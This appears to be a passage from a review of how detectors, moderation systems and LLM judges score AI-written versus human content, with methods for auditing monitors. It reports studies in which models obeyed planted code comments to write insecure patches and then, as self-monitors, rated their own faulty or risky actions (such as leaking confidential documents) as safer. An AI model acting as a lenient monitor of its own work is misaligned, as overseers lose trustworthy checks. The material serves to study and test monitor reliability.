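The F1 scores are also a poor way to compare sources, because they depend on how much of the text is hateful. A detector that catches 90% of hateful text and flags 20% of harmless text has an F1 of 0.86 if half of the text is hateful, but 0.49 if only a tenth is. In this study, 72% of GPT-3.5's samples were hateful and 31% of GPT-4's were. The human posts may also have been harder to classify, since the AI samples were direct answers to requests about a named group.

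Shen and colleagues removed words one at a time and measured how the detectors' scores changed. The most influential word for Perspective, Moderation and TweetHate was "gay", which is also common in harmless text. Perspective's F1 on human posts was higher for posts about gay people (0.804) than for posts about straight people (0.757). On AI text, it was lower for text about gay people (0.667) than for text about straight people (0.834). A detector that seems fair to a group on human posts may therefore be less fair to it on AI text.

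### Tests of moderation systems in 2026

In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment and added OpenAI's newer omni-moderation model, which scored 0.941 on the original GPT-3.5 samples, 0.658 on the GPT-4 samples and 0.520 on human posts. All eight detectors that they tested on human posts, including Perspective, did worse on those posts than on GPT-4's text.

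Some of these results depend on the cutoffs, which Becker and colleagues set to maximise F1. In one test, Perspective flagged 595 statements about gay people, but 508 of them were not hateful, including one by someone who was glad to be gay. The original study's results did not show this problem, so the researchers blame their own cutoffs.

Becker and colleagues also collected new samples from nine language models. GPT-4, GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS produced no hateful samples, so for these models the test could measure only false alarms. Across all the new samples, omni-moderation had the highest F1, at 0.891, but they think it probably benefited because the labels came from GPT-5-mini, another OpenAI model. In a check on 900 samples, GPT-5-mini's labels matched human ones 87.6% of the time. It labelled 58 harmless samples as hateful and 19 hateful samples as harmless, so the test would overrate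 a detector that flags text too readily.

Researchers can repeat these tests on Perspective only until the end of 2026, when Google is closing the service, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

Two other tests from 2026 each covered only one source. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* tested detectors on tweets and found low precision even among the highest-scoring ones. Low precision is common when hateful posts are rare. If 1% of 10,000 posts are hateful, a detector that catches 90% of those and flags 5% of the rest will raise 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones. A higher false-alarm rate for one source could then affect far more posts than a higher miss rate.

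*Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) used human labels to test three moderation systems on AI-generated images. In one comparison, Google's ShieldGemma caught only 37.2% of the harmful images, and performance on images showing stereotypes was close to random. The test included no photographs or human-made pictures for comparison, so these results are not evidence that the systems are more lenient towards AI images.

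### True articles flagged as false

Detectors of false news have shown a strong bias against AI text. In *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) trained ten detectors from five language models, including BERT and RoBERTa, in two sizes each. The training data contained true and false articles by people, and false articles that ChatGPT had written from the headlines and summaries of the human ones, but no true articles by AI.

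On celebrity news from GossipCop, the detectors caught 98% to 100% of the false articles written by ChatGPT but 56% to 78% of those written by people. The researchers then had ChatGPT paraphrase true human articles. The large version of RoBERTa flagged 76% of these paraphrases as false, compared with 19% of true human articles. Poor paraphrasing probably doesn't explain the difference, because two of the researchers rated samples of the paraphrases about as readable and believable as the originals.

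On a smaller set of political articles from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, all ten detectors wrongly favored human text, flagging true AI paraphrases more often than false human articles. The large RoBERTa detector flagged 74% of the true AI paraphrases and 68% of the false human articles.

Su, Zhuo and colleagues suggest that the detectors had learned a shortcut. Every AI article in training was false, so a detector could classify those articles correctly by recognising AI prose. AI-written and human-written false articles differed on most of the text features the researchers measured, such as average word length, while false and true human-written articles differed on far fewer.

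The researchers tested this explanation on the GossipCop articles with a simpler classifier, from which they removed the features that separated AI-written from human-written false news. Its accuracy fell from 95.8% to 86.5% on AI-written false articles and rose from 47.3% to 53.9% on human-written ones. This supports the shortcut explanation, but the classifier also got worse at recognising true human-written articles, so some of the removed features had been useful.

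Adding ChatGPT's paraphrases of true articles to the training data was a more effective remedy. On GossipCop, the share of true AI-written articles that the large RoBERTa wrongly flagged fell from 76% to 9%, and the share of false human-written articles it missed fell from 22% to 16%. Both error rates also fell for the other nine detectors.

### How training data changes the direction of the error

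In *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models*, Su, Cardie and Nakov (2023) varied how much of the true and false training news came from AI. The table gives the large RoBERTa's error rates on GossipCop articles.

| True articles in training | False articles in training | False alarms, human | False alarms, AI | Misses, human | Misses, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All human | All human | 16.3% | 20.1% | 22.2% | 14.6% |
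| All human | Half AI | 19.4% | 80.5% | 24.6% | 0.2% |
| All human | All AI | 2.5% | 80.2% | 87.9% | 0.2% |
| Half AI | All human | 24.1% | 2.8% | 20.1% | 79.6% |
| All AI | All human | 71.0% | 5.3% | 7.8% | 95.6% |
| Half AI | Half AI | 33.4% | 13.2% | 16.0% | 0.7% |

The detector flagged most true AI articles as false when only the false training articles included AI text, and it missed most false AI articles when only the true training articles did. When all the true training articles came from AI and all the false ones from people, it flagged 5.3% of true AI articles and 4.4% of false ones, so it could not tell the two apart.

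Overall accuracy can hide these errors. Suppose a developer trains the detector on true human articles and false AI articles. Its accuracy is 98.7% on a test with equal numbers of each. Adding false human articles and true AI articles in the same numbers lowers it to 57.3%, because the detector has mostly learned to recognise AI writing.

Training only on human articles gave the most balanced results. The ten detectors showed no consistent difference between true human and true AI articles, although eight of them caught AI falsehoods more often than human ones. A detector trained only on human articles does not necessarily invert.

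But the balance did not always carry over to other news. On the PolitiFact articles, the large RoBERTa trained only on human text flagged 69% of true human articles as false, compared with 26% of true AI ones. It also missed 38% of human falsehoods and 22% of AI ones, so it was worse at judging human articles whether they were true or false. The true human articles in that set were much longer on average than the false ones, which may have caused errors in a detector trained on celebrity news. Su, Cardie and Nakov recommend training only on human text if the detector will judge news like its training data, and adding some AI text if it will judge other kinds.

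Adding true AI articles to the training data also makes detectors flag more true human articles. When half of the false training articles were AI-written, making half of the true ones AI-written cut the large RoBERTa's false alarms on true AI articles from 80.5% to 13.2% but raised its false alarms on true human articles from 19.4% to 33.4%. All ten detectors flagged more true human articles after this change, by 7 to 14 percentage points. Part of the increase may be due to having fewer true human articles to learn from.

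### When a language model rewords the news

A later study, *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering* (Das and Dodge, 2025), found smaller and less consistent effects. Das and Dodge had GPT, Llama and an older model, Pegasus, paraphrase true and false items from two collections, then compared 17 detectors on the originals and the paraphrases.

The first collection contained about 10,500 true and false items about COVID-19. All 17 detectors did worse on all three sets of paraphrases than on the human text. BERT's F1 fell from 0.930 on human text to 0.922 on GPT's paraphrases, 0.902 on Llama's and 0.877 on Pegasus's. Pegasus's paraphrases were also the least similar in meaning to the originals, so the original labels may no longer have been correct for some of them.

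The second collection, LIAR, contains politicians' statements with six labels, from "true" to "pants on fire". F1 rose for 13 detectors and fell for four when GPT paraphrased the statements, and rose for eight and fell for nine when Pegasus did. No detector's F1 exceeded 0.27 on any version of the statements, so these changes are weak evidence about the effect of paraphrasing.

Das and Dodge suggest that paraphrasing sometimes changes a text's tone. In one example, BERT correctly identified a false item but accepted Llama's more positive paraphrase of it. About 7% of GPT's paraphrases of the COVID-19 items had a large change in sentiment. Das and Dodge say a fuller study would have to confirm whether such changes cause the errors.

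Das and Dodge conclude that language models can help false news evade detection. But Das and Dodge also paraphrased true items, and their metrics, F1 and accuracy, combine errors on true and false items. The lower COVID-19 scores could mean that detectors passed more false items, flagged more true ones, or did both.

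## How a monitor's verdict depends on who it thinks the author is

Most monitors described so far receive only the item they score. A language model used as a monitor may also receive information about who made the item, such as a byline, a file name or the item's place in a conversation. This information can change the score even when the item stays the same.

An LLM judge may therefore overrate a piece of AI work because of its style or because of its stated or apparent author. To isolate the effect of the author, researchers present one item in two ways and compare the scores:

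attribution effect = score as A's work − score as B's work

Style and quality are identical in the two scores, so they cancel out, leaving only the attribution and some random variation.

### Rating an action afresh or as a follow-up

AI agents that write code or operate a computer often check their own work. The simplest way to make them do so is to ask a follow-up question in the same conversation, which takes little extra compute because the model can reuse processing it has already done. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether checking work this way makes the model more lenient.

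A chat model reads a conversation as a series of turns from the user and the model. In the baseline format, the action appeared in the first user turn of a new conversation. In the previous-turn format, it appeared as the model's own earlier turn, and the user then asked for a rating. In the same-turn format, the model produced the action and rated it in one response.

Ten models rated code and computer actions, mostly from 0 to 10. The clearest results concern patches (changes to a program's code) for real software problems, because running the project's tests shows which patches work. When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a fresh conversation, its AUROC (the chance of rating a working patch above a faulty one) was 0.99. This fell to 0.89 when it rated a patch in the same turn it wrote it, and to 0.92 in a later turn. In those two cases, ratings rose more for faulty patches than for working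 ones, which narrowed the gap between them.

Other tasks involved safety. Khullar and colleagues planted comments in code files telling the model to write something insecure, and kept only the patches that followed those instructions. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own. In a simulation where models handled company email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 in a fresh conversation, but 0 when the leak was its own earlier action. Large shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

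A fresh conversation changes more than the apparent author. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) points out that a model reviewing its work in the same session may anchor on its first answer, and that models do worse as their input gets longer. Either problem could weaken a follow-up review, regardless of who wrote the code. But when Khullar and colleagues put another model's patch in the same place in the conversation, the bias was usually much weaker or absent. The team's LessWrong post, *Self-Attribution Bias: When AI Monitors Go Easy on Themselves*, also reports that in a fresh conversation the models rated their own patches about as favourably as other models' patches, so they did not simply prefer their own code.

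Not every kind of self-review shows the bias. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, had four models write drafts that broke a simple rule, such as using only capital letters. A program then confirmed that a proposed edit would fix the error. The model that wrote the draft rejected the fix 15.3% of the time, compared with 20.4% for a different model in a fresh conversation. The difference of −5.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval −12.9 to 2.7) is not evidence that models defend their own drafts.

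The comparison is imperfect because the second model was always from another family, and some families were much stricter than others. The task was also easier than a safety review because the user had already pointed to a specific change, whereas Khullar and colleagues' monitors had to find the problem.

### Why stating the author did little

Khullar and colleagues also varied whether the fresh conversation told the model that it had written an insecure patch, told it that another model had, or named no author. Each model's average scores typically stayed within half a point of one another across the three wordings. Moving the patch into the model's own earlier turn lowered the patch's risk rating much more.

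The reason is not yet clear, but G. and Lindsey (2026) offer a possible one in *From Simulation to Enaction*. They measured how uncertain models were about the next token and found that models trained as assistants were more certain when reading their own text than when reading other models' text. Certainty was greatest when the text appeared in the assistant's turn. Llama 3.1 70B showed almost no difference before its assistant training. Among assistant models, the effect was nearly absent in the smallest, with about 2 billion parameters, and largest in those with about 70 billion.

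The models could also report when someone had inserted text into their response, but through a different internal mechanism. If leniency depends on the automatic signal, a sentence such as "you wrote this" may not trigger leniency. This would also explain why another model's patch had little effect in the same position. The connection is speculative because G. and Lindsey did not study ratings.

Khullar and colleagues varied how many tokens Claude Sonnet 4 could use for hidden reasoning when it judged the risk of code, and the bias did not steadily shrink as the token limit rose. They conclude that too little deliberation is not the main cause. Even with extra reasoning, the model still starts from a conversation in which the patch is its own. The bias did weaken in some cases, but Khullar and colleagues suspect this happened because the conversation left out the hidden reasoning behind the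 action, so it no longer closely matched what the model had originally produced.

### What tests on fixed examples miss

A developer may test a self-monitor on a fixed set of actions by people or other models, even though in live use it will judge its own. Khullar and colleagues' code results show how misleading such a test can be. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches as if they were its own, its AUROC was 0.99 in both formats. When GPT-5 rated its own patches, its AUROC was 0.89 in one format and 0.92 in the other.

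This comparison changes both the monitor and the true author, but a difference in the monitors' ability probably doesn't explain the gap. GPT-5 could tell good patches from bad, since it also reached 0.99 on its own patches in a fresh conversation.

The error can also make a carefully chosen cutoff fail. Suppose faulty patches in the fixed test score 2, 3, 4 or 5 equally often and working ones score at least 7. A developer who approves anything scoring 6 or more will make no mistakes in the test. If the monitor adds two points to its own faulty patches in live use, they will score 4, 5, 6 or 7, and half of them will pass.

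Fixed examples reveal the bias in some tasks. In Khullar and colleagues' set of 200 computer-use scenarios, half of them about phishing or scam emails, the models' ratings shifted clearly even though the models had not chosen the actions. An earlier version of the work, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, reports that models rated clicking a phishing link 20% less risky after being forced to click it than when they judged the click in isolation. A bad result on fixed examples is therefore a useful warning, but a good result is only weak evidence that a self-monitor is reliable.

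These studies used short, simple tasks, so it is unclear how large the bias would be after hundreds of steps, or when an agent takes a seriously harmful action without prompting.

### "Your own" and "another language model"

Explicit labels have a measurable effect in more subjective tasks. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models choose 20 story elements from a pool of 200 sentences, then rate one another's selections from 1 to 7. No model wrote any text, so none could recognise its own prose. But their selections differed enough that a simple classifier identified the model behind a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

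Without labels, seven of the ten models gave their own selections higher average scores. This preference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for selection quality and judge strictness and excluded two judges that hardly varied their scores. For those two judges, at least 81% of ratings on each criterion fell on two adjacent values.

They then paired selections that a judge had scored about equally. They labelled each selection once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model". The table shows the average scores.

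| Who made the selection | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the score by 0.43 points, while the true author made almost no difference. All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own than to those labelled as another model's. Compared with their unlabelled scores, six judges raised their scores under the "own" label and lowered them under the "other model" label. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores under the "own" label, GPT-5.5 only lowered them under the "other model" label, and Llama 4 Maverick lowered them under both.

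Chae and colleagues found a smaller effect when they repeated the test with research proposals that another model had rewritten in a uniform style. On a 10-point scale, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points and novelty by 0.24, but lowered feasibility by 0.12.

These results conflict less with Khullar and colleagues' than they first seem to. An effect of 0.2 points would fit within the half-point range that Khullar and colleagues found when they varied the stated author. It would matter in a close ranking of proposals, but it is far smaller than a drop in risk rating from 9 to 0.

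### Human labels and AI labels

Text can also be labeled as written by a person or an AI. Haverals and Martin compared correct and swapped labels on literary passages, first with GPT-4's passages and then with passages by 14 models that also served as judges. *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier, similar test on people, in which crowd workers compared human and AI versions of reworded encyclopedia text, news summaries and persuasive paragraphs. The table shows how often each group chose the text that AI had actually written.

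| Judges and texts | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models, GPT-4's literary passages | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |
| People, GPT-4's literary passages | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| AI models, 14 models' literary passages | 54.5% | 39.9% | 65.7% |
| People, reworded text | 51.2% | 35.2% | 68.4% |
| People, news summaries | 55.0% | 39.2% | 76.5% |
| People, persuasive paragraphs | 51.1% | 36.3% | 68.4% |

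In every row, AI text did worst when its label was correct and best when the label said a person had written it. In all but the first row, the judges slightly preferred AI text when there were no labels and human text when the labels were correct.

Models are not always more suggestible than people. Haverals and Martin conclude that models amplify a human bias, because swapping the labels in their first experiment moved the models' choices by 34.3 points and people's by 13.7. But the crowd workers' choices moved by 32 to 37 points, and *Label Over Logic?* (2026) reports that information about the source swayed people more than language models when both judged fallacies.

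The first labels in Haverals and Martin's study named Queneau, whose fame might have given the human passages extra prestige. The models showed a similar bias when the labels were just "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", and when the AI passage was attributed to "an award-winning AI".

Labels affected judges' choices even when anyone could check whether a story followed the rule. One exercise required a story without the letter "e". The human version obeyed the rule, while GPT-4's broke it nine times. AI judges chose GPT-4's version 28.9% of the time with correct labels and 63.9% when it was labeled as human-written. Human judges chose it less often under the human label, 18.2% of the time compared with 38.7% under the correct one, although only about 30 people judged the exercise under each condition.

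The judges' explanations changed along with their choices. Haverals and Martin collected 5,846 cases in which a model judged the same two passages with correct and with swapped labels. The model changed its choice in 32.5% of them. When a model cited the rules of the exercise both times, it used them to support different passages in 30.1% of cases, compared with 9.0% when it cited clarity both times. A convincing explanation from an LLM judge therefore doesn't guarantee that the judge based its verdict on the text itself.

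Haverals and Martin suggest that models learned this bias from human writing that criticises AI work, and from training that rewards agreement with human preferences. Neither study tested where the bias comes from.

Evaluators can sometimes identify the author even when the labels are hidden. In Wang and colleagues' multilingual study, one annotator identified the source of every Russian news article and favoured the human ones, while two less accurate annotators preferred the AI versions. Workers in the study by Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues, by contrast, could barely tell the sources apart, guessing correctly between 50% and 57% of the time.

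### One document, several file names

Authorship labels can reach a judge by accident, for example through a file name. For *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) wrote four documents himself and had GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon score the writing from 0 to 10. The file name was neutral or credited a person or an AI system, as in "Document_from_Claude.md". Each judge scored each version 152 times.

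On average, AI names changed scores only slightly compared with the neutral name and the name Sergey. They lowered scores by 0.09 points for GPT and 0.20 for Gemini, and raised them by 0.12 for Claude. The effect on a single document could be much larger. Claude scored an exam answer 0.75 points higher under its own name than under its rivals' names, but a book extract 0.56 points lower.

Popov had written every document in that experiment without AI, so the judges could not have been responding to AI prose. In a second experiment, he had the three systems write 90 texts, which let him measure the effects of style and label separately.

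| Judge | Extra points for its own family's text, no author named | Effect of an AI name compared with a human name |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.34 | −0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.28 | −0.12 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | +0.55 | −0.13 |

GPT and Gemini favoured text from their own families when the file name was neutral, but both scored the same text lower under an AI name than under a human name. The first column adjusts for how strict each judge was and how well each system wrote, but some of the difference could still come from a judge's criteria for good writing.

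Popov put the file name in the prompt instead of uploading files. In a small follow-up with Claude and one document, both the scores and the effect of the label changed when he uploaded the file, so his figures may not apply to other ways of submitting a document.

### When disclosure reverses a preference

Naming the author reverses a preference only if the label has a stronger effect than the text. In Haverals and Martin's larger experiment, AI judges chose AI passages 54.5% of the time without labels, which is odds of 1.20 to 1. Correct labels cut those odds by 45%, to 0.66 to 1. If labels had the same effect elsewhere, they would reverse any preference for AI text weaker than about 64%. The models in Laurito and colleagues' study chose GPT-4's product descriptions 89% of the time, so under the same assumption they would still choose them about 82% of the time with correct labels.

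Some scientific conferences now require paper authors to state how they used AI. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls et al., 2026) took 150 submissions to ICLR 2027 and changed only this statement. Six AI reviewers then rated the papers from 0 to 10.

Stating that AI had helped with writing, code or research made no statistically significant difference to the reviewers' ratings. The average rating changed by between −0.07 and +0.13 points compared with a statement that the authors had used no AI. Three reviewers gave significantly lower ratings when told that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments. When asked for a rating without a written review, Gemini 4 Argon lowered its score by 0.48 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 0.19. All six reviewers gave lower ratings when told that AI had done everything, with penalties from 0.22 to 4.12 points.

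Gemini 3.1 Pro was also a reviewer in Li and colleagues' simulated conference, where it scored fully AI-written papers 0.14 points higher than human ones with no information about who wrote them. In Leysen and colleagues' study, the statement that AI had done everything lowered Gemini's ratings by 0.42 to 0.47 points. If the same penalty applied in the simulated conference, disclosure would turn the AI-written papers' lead into a deficit of about 0.3 points. The statement about help with writing lowered Gemini's ratings by only 0.03 to 0.07 points, which was not statistically significant. A change of that size would shrink the lead but not reverse it.

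Reviewers may have good reason to doubt experiments that an AI ran. But Leysen and colleagues argue that doubt should lead them to examine the evidence more closely, whereas these reviewers lowered their ratings without checking any code or data. Besides the AI's role, the statements also differed in whether the authors took responsibility for the content. Of the statements that disclosed AI use, only the one that credited AI with everything did not include this.

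Even a small penalty can get a paper rejected. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference in which one AI reviewer accepted the top 27.4% of papers. They then changed one accepted paper at a time to disclose that an agent had run its experiments. Reviewers with a significant penalty rejected 8 to 18 percentage points more of the accepted papers than they would have in a second review without the disclosure. Authors facing such a reviewer would have a reason to understate what the AI did.

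## How to test a monitor for inversion

To test whether a monitor's signal inverts, a developer needs items whose source is known, which are rare in live use, and an independent measure of each item's quality. Overall accuracy is not enough, because a monitor can be right most of the time and still make nearly all its mistakes in one direction.

### Preparing the test

The developer should first state precisely which property the monitor is meant to measure. A high score on an admissions essay, for example, can accurately measure the text but misrepresent how well the applicant writes without help.

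The reference judgments should not depend on the cues the monitor uses. For code, the developer can run the program's tests. For essays, experts can mark the reasoning separately from the language, so that good grammar does not raise the reference score along with the monitor's. Verdicts from other language models, which Chen, Wang and colleagues use as their reference, are cheaper, but they cannot reveal a bias toward AI prose that those models share with the monitor.

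The developer then pairs human and AI items on the same task. The items from each source should cover the whole range of quality. If every AI item is merely competent, the test cannot show whether the monitor would score an excellent one high or a terrible one low. Using weak language models as well as strong ones helps to cover that range.

Matching the pairs too closely can hide the bias the developer is looking for. A monitor that overrates AI answers because they are long will seem fair on pairs of equal length. The developer can match pairs by task alone, then repeat the test with answers of equal length to see how much of the bias length explains. The developer should also choose the pairs before seeing the monitor's scores, since picking pairs in which the AI answer scored much higher would exaggerate the bias.

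The experts should not know who or what produced each item, so the developer has to remove bylines, file names and stray chatbot phrases such as "I hope this helps". After giving their verdicts, the experts can guess the source of each item. If they guess well, dislike of AI may have influenced their verdicts. The developer should also hide the source from the monitor, unless the monitor will have that information in live use. In that case, the developer should run the test both with and without the source.

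A monitor that compares two items should judge every pair in both orders. It may then pick the human item twice, the AI item twice, or a different item each time because it favours one position. In the data behind *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, GPT-3.5 picked the second of two film summaries about nine times in ten in one run, and Llama 3.1 picked the first of two product descriptions 92% of the time in another. Across 27 runs, the AI text's share of choices changed by 14.5 percentage points on average when pairs decided by position were left out.

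Before running the monitor, the developer should write down how large a difference in error rates will count as inversion, how to treat ties and refusals, and which items to exclude. Without a fixed rule, the developer could easily pick a measure that gives the desired answer. A reasonable rule might be that a monitor favours AI if its error rate is at least 10 percentage points higher when the human item is better than when the AI item is better, and the 95% confidence interval for that difference excludes zero.

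### A worked audit

Suppose a developer tests an LLM judge on 200 pairs of essays, and blinded experts decide which essay in each pair is better. These invented results show what overall accuracy can hide.

| Experts prefer | Pairs | Judge picks human essay | Judge picks AI essay | Judge's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human essay | 120 | 48 | 72 | 60% |
| AI essay | 80 | 12 | 68 | 15% |
| Total | 200 | 60 | 140 | 42% |

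The judge agrees with the experts in 116 pairs, an accuracy of 58%, which is better than chance. But it is wrong in 60% of the pairs where the human essay is better (95% interval about 51% to 69%) and in 15% of those where the AI essay is better (about 7% to 23%). The difference is 45 points, with an interval of about 33 to 57, so by the rule above the judge favours AI.

The judge responds to quality, since it picks the AI essay 85% of the time when that essay is better and 60% of the time when it is worse. But it favors AI essays so strongly that a better human essay usually loses.

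Overall accuracy also depends on how often the AI essay is the better one in a pair, so a single accuracy figure partly reflects how good the AI essays in the test were. The same judge would be 80.5% accurate if the AI essay were better in 90% of the pairs, but only 44.5% accurate if the human essay were better in 90%.

Roytburg and colleagues split a judge's bias towards its own answers into "unearned credit" and "unrecognized merit", and the same calculation works here:

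lean towards AI = undeserved AI wins − undeserved human wins = 72/200 − 12/200 = 30 points

The judge's lean is the gap between how often it picks the AI essay (70%) and how often the experts do (40%). A judge with no lean can still be inaccurate. If it wrongly picked the AI essay in 60 of 200 pairs and wrongly picked the human essay in another 60, its lean would be zero but its accuracy would be only 40%. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore report both how often a reward model chooses a given kind of response and how often it disagrees with people on individual pairs.

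The judge might also do badly on the 120 pairs because those essays are hard to compare. To check this, the developer can replace each losing AI essay with a human essay on the same question that the experts consider equally weak:

excess = P(judge picks the worse AI essay) − P(judge picks the worse human essay)

If the judge picks the weaker human essay in 35% of these control pairs, the excess is 25 points. The other 35 points would be ordinary errors that the judge also makes when both essays are human. Roytburg and colleagues control for self-preference in the same way, by replacing the judge's own answer with another model's inferior answer.

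### When the experts are wrong

Even good experts make mistakes, and these distort both error rates. Suppose they choose the wrong essay in 10% of pairs, at random, and the human essay is really better in 125 of the 200. They will correctly prefer it in 112.5 of those pairs on average and wrongly prefer it in 7.5 of the other 75, which gives the 120 in the table. If m is the share of pairs in a row that the experts got wrong, then

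observed error rate = (1 − m) × true error rate in this row + m × (1 − true error rate in the other row)

The value of m is 7.5/120, or about 6%, for the row where experts prefer the human essay, and 12.5/80, or about 16%, for the other row. Solving the two equations gives true error rates of 58% and 10%, so the judge was slightly more accurate than it seemed, but its errors were just as lopsided.

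Random expert errors can also make a perfect judge look biased, as they can in tests of self-preference. With the same experts, a perfect judge would seem to be wrong in 6% of the pairs where the experts rated the human essay better and 16% of the other pairs, so it would seem to favour human essays.

Experts who share a prejudice against AI prose can make an accurate judge look biased towards AI. Suppose each source is really better in 100 pairs, but the experts recognise AI prose and wrongly reject 20 of the better AI essays. They would again report 120 human wins and 80 AI wins. A perfect judge would then seem wrong in 17% of the reported human wins and none of the AI wins. The judge in the worked audit would still fail. Even if all 20 expert mistakes were among its 72 apparent errors, it would be wrong in 52 of the 100 pairs where the human essay was really better, and in 12 of the 100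 where the AI essay was.

If several experts judge each pair independently, their rate of agreement can be used to estimate their random errors. For example, two experts who are each wrong 10% of the time will agree on 82% of pairs. Taking the majority verdict of three experts reduces these errors. If each expert is wrong 20% of the time, the majority is wrong on only about 10% of pairs. Agreement cannot reveal a prejudice that all the experts share, so their guesses about the source are useful.

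### Offset and slope in one regression

Pairs show which item wins, but not how the score changes with quality. If the monitor scores items separately, the developer can fit a regression to all of them:

S = b0 + b1T + b2A + b3AT

S is the monitor's score, T is the reference judgment of the item, and A is 1 for AI items and 0 for human ones. The fitted line is b0 + b1T for human items and (b0 + b2) + (b1 + b3)T for AI items. The coefficient b2 is the AI line's offset from the human line at T = 0, and b3 is the AI slope minus the human slope.

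The hypothetical monitor described earlier gave human essays 1 + 0.8T and AI essays 5 + 0.2T, so b1 is 0.8, b2 is 4 and b3 is −0.6. The AI advantage at quality T is b2 + b3T, which is four points at T = 0 and one point at T = 5. The test may contain no essays of quality 0, so it is clearer to subtract the average quality from T before fitting the equation, which makes b2 the AI advantage at average quality.

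Slope reversal means that b1 is positive and the AI slope, b1 + b3, is negative. A negative b3 is not enough. With b1 at 0.8 and b3 at −0.6, the AI slope is 0.2, so better AI essays still score higher. When the AI line was 8 − 0.2T, b3 was −1.0 and the slope did reverse. The developer therefore needs a confidence interval for b1 + b3. A simple way to get one is to refit the model with A coded as 0 for AI items and 1 for human ones, which makes the coefficient on T the AI slope.

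Errors in the reference also flatten both slopes in the regression, and they can create an offset when the sources differ in average quality. Suppose a fair monitor's scores rise one point for each point of true quality, human essays average 7 and AI essays average 5, and random error makes up 20% of the variation in experts' ratings within each source. A human essay that the experts rate 6 is probably a little better than that, and an AI essay that they rate 6 is probably a little worse. The fair monitor would therefore seem to underrate AI essays by 0.4 points (0.2 × 2), and a monitor that really overrated them by 0.4 points would appear fair.

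A test with several judges must also allow for some being stricter than others. In their test without labels, Chae and colleagues adjusted separately for each judge, each model that made selections, and each selection, since every judge scored every selection three times. In the raw scores, Kimi K2.6 gave its own selections 1.09 points more than other models', which suggested a strong bias, but nearly every judge rated Kimi's selections among the best. After the adjustments, judges favored their own selections by an average of 0.18 points across all ten judges, and by 0.003 points without the two that hardly varied their scores.

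### Uniform and non-uniform bias in exams

Exam developers have used this kind of regression for decades to check whether a question is fair to different groups. Two groups may have different pass rates because one knows more than the other, so researchers first match people on the ability the exam is meant to measure, as Zumbo explains in an overview of the field. A question shows differential item functioning (DIF) if equally able people from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly.

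*Contingency Table Models for Assessing Item Bias* (Mellenbergh, 1982) distinguishes uniform from non-uniform bias. Uniform bias gives one group the same kind of advantage at every level of ability, which corresponds to an offset. When the bias is non-uniform, the advantage changes with ability, which corresponds to a difference in slope.

In 1990, Swaminathan and Rogers introduced a test for both using logistic regression, which suits questions with right and wrong answers. Paek (2009), in *Three Statistical Testing Procedures in Logistic Regression*, describes it as a comparison of three models:

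- M0: η = β0 + β1T
- M1: η = β0 + β1T + β2G
- M2: η = β0 + β1T + β2G + β3TG

T is the person's total score, G marks the group, and the probability of a correct answer is e^η ÷ (1 + e^η). If M1 fits significantly better than M0, there is uniform DIF. If M2 fits significantly better than M1, there is non-uniform DIF. Comparing M0 with M2 tests for both at once, but in Paek's simulations it generally detected DIF less often than the test for the specific kind present. Paek recommends testing for non-uniform DIF first. The same models can be used for a monitor that passes or flags items. T is then the reference judgment, G marks whether the item is AI output, and a pass takes the place of a correct answer.

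An older method, the Mantel–Haenszel procedure, compares the groups at each level of ability and combines the results into a single odds ratio. The combined ratio can miss a bias that changes direction from one level to another. Suppose a monitor passes 40% of weak AI essays and 20% of weak human ones, but 60% of strong AI essays and 80% of strong human ones. With 100 essays of each kind, the AI advantage among weak essays cancels the disadvantage among strong ones, and the combined odds ratio is 1, as if there were no bias.

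Simulations confirm that Mantel–Haenszel is weak at detecting non-uniform DIF. *A comparison of logistic regression and Mantel-Haenszel procedures* (Rogers and Swaminathan, 1993) found that logistic regression was as powerful for uniform DIF and more powerful for non-uniform DIF. *Identification of items that show nonuniform DIF* (Narayanan and Swaminathan, 1996) simulated 384 conditions and found that Mantel–Haenszel was not very effective when the advantage switched from one group to the other. Logistic regression did better but raised more false alarms than expected. The advantage can switch without a slope reversal, as in the essay example, where strong AI essays still pass more often than weak ones.

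Exam developers usually match people on their total score, which includes the suspect questions, but they can drop those questions from the total and repeat the analysis. Zwick (2012), in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures*, concludes that this improves detection when most of the bias favours one group but can reduce it when the biases are balanced. Matching on a monitor's own scores would be worse. If the monitor overrates all AI work by the same amount, those scores alone can't reveal it, so T has to come from an independent reference.

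*Differential Item Functioning* points out that biases in separate questions can also cancel out in the total score, and the same can happen when an LLM judge scores several criteria. In Chae and colleagues' test with research proposals, labelling a proposal as the judge's own raised its score for novelty but lowered its score for feasibility. A developer should therefore test each criterion as well as the total.

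### Choosing a design

| Question | Design | Main result |
|---|---|---|
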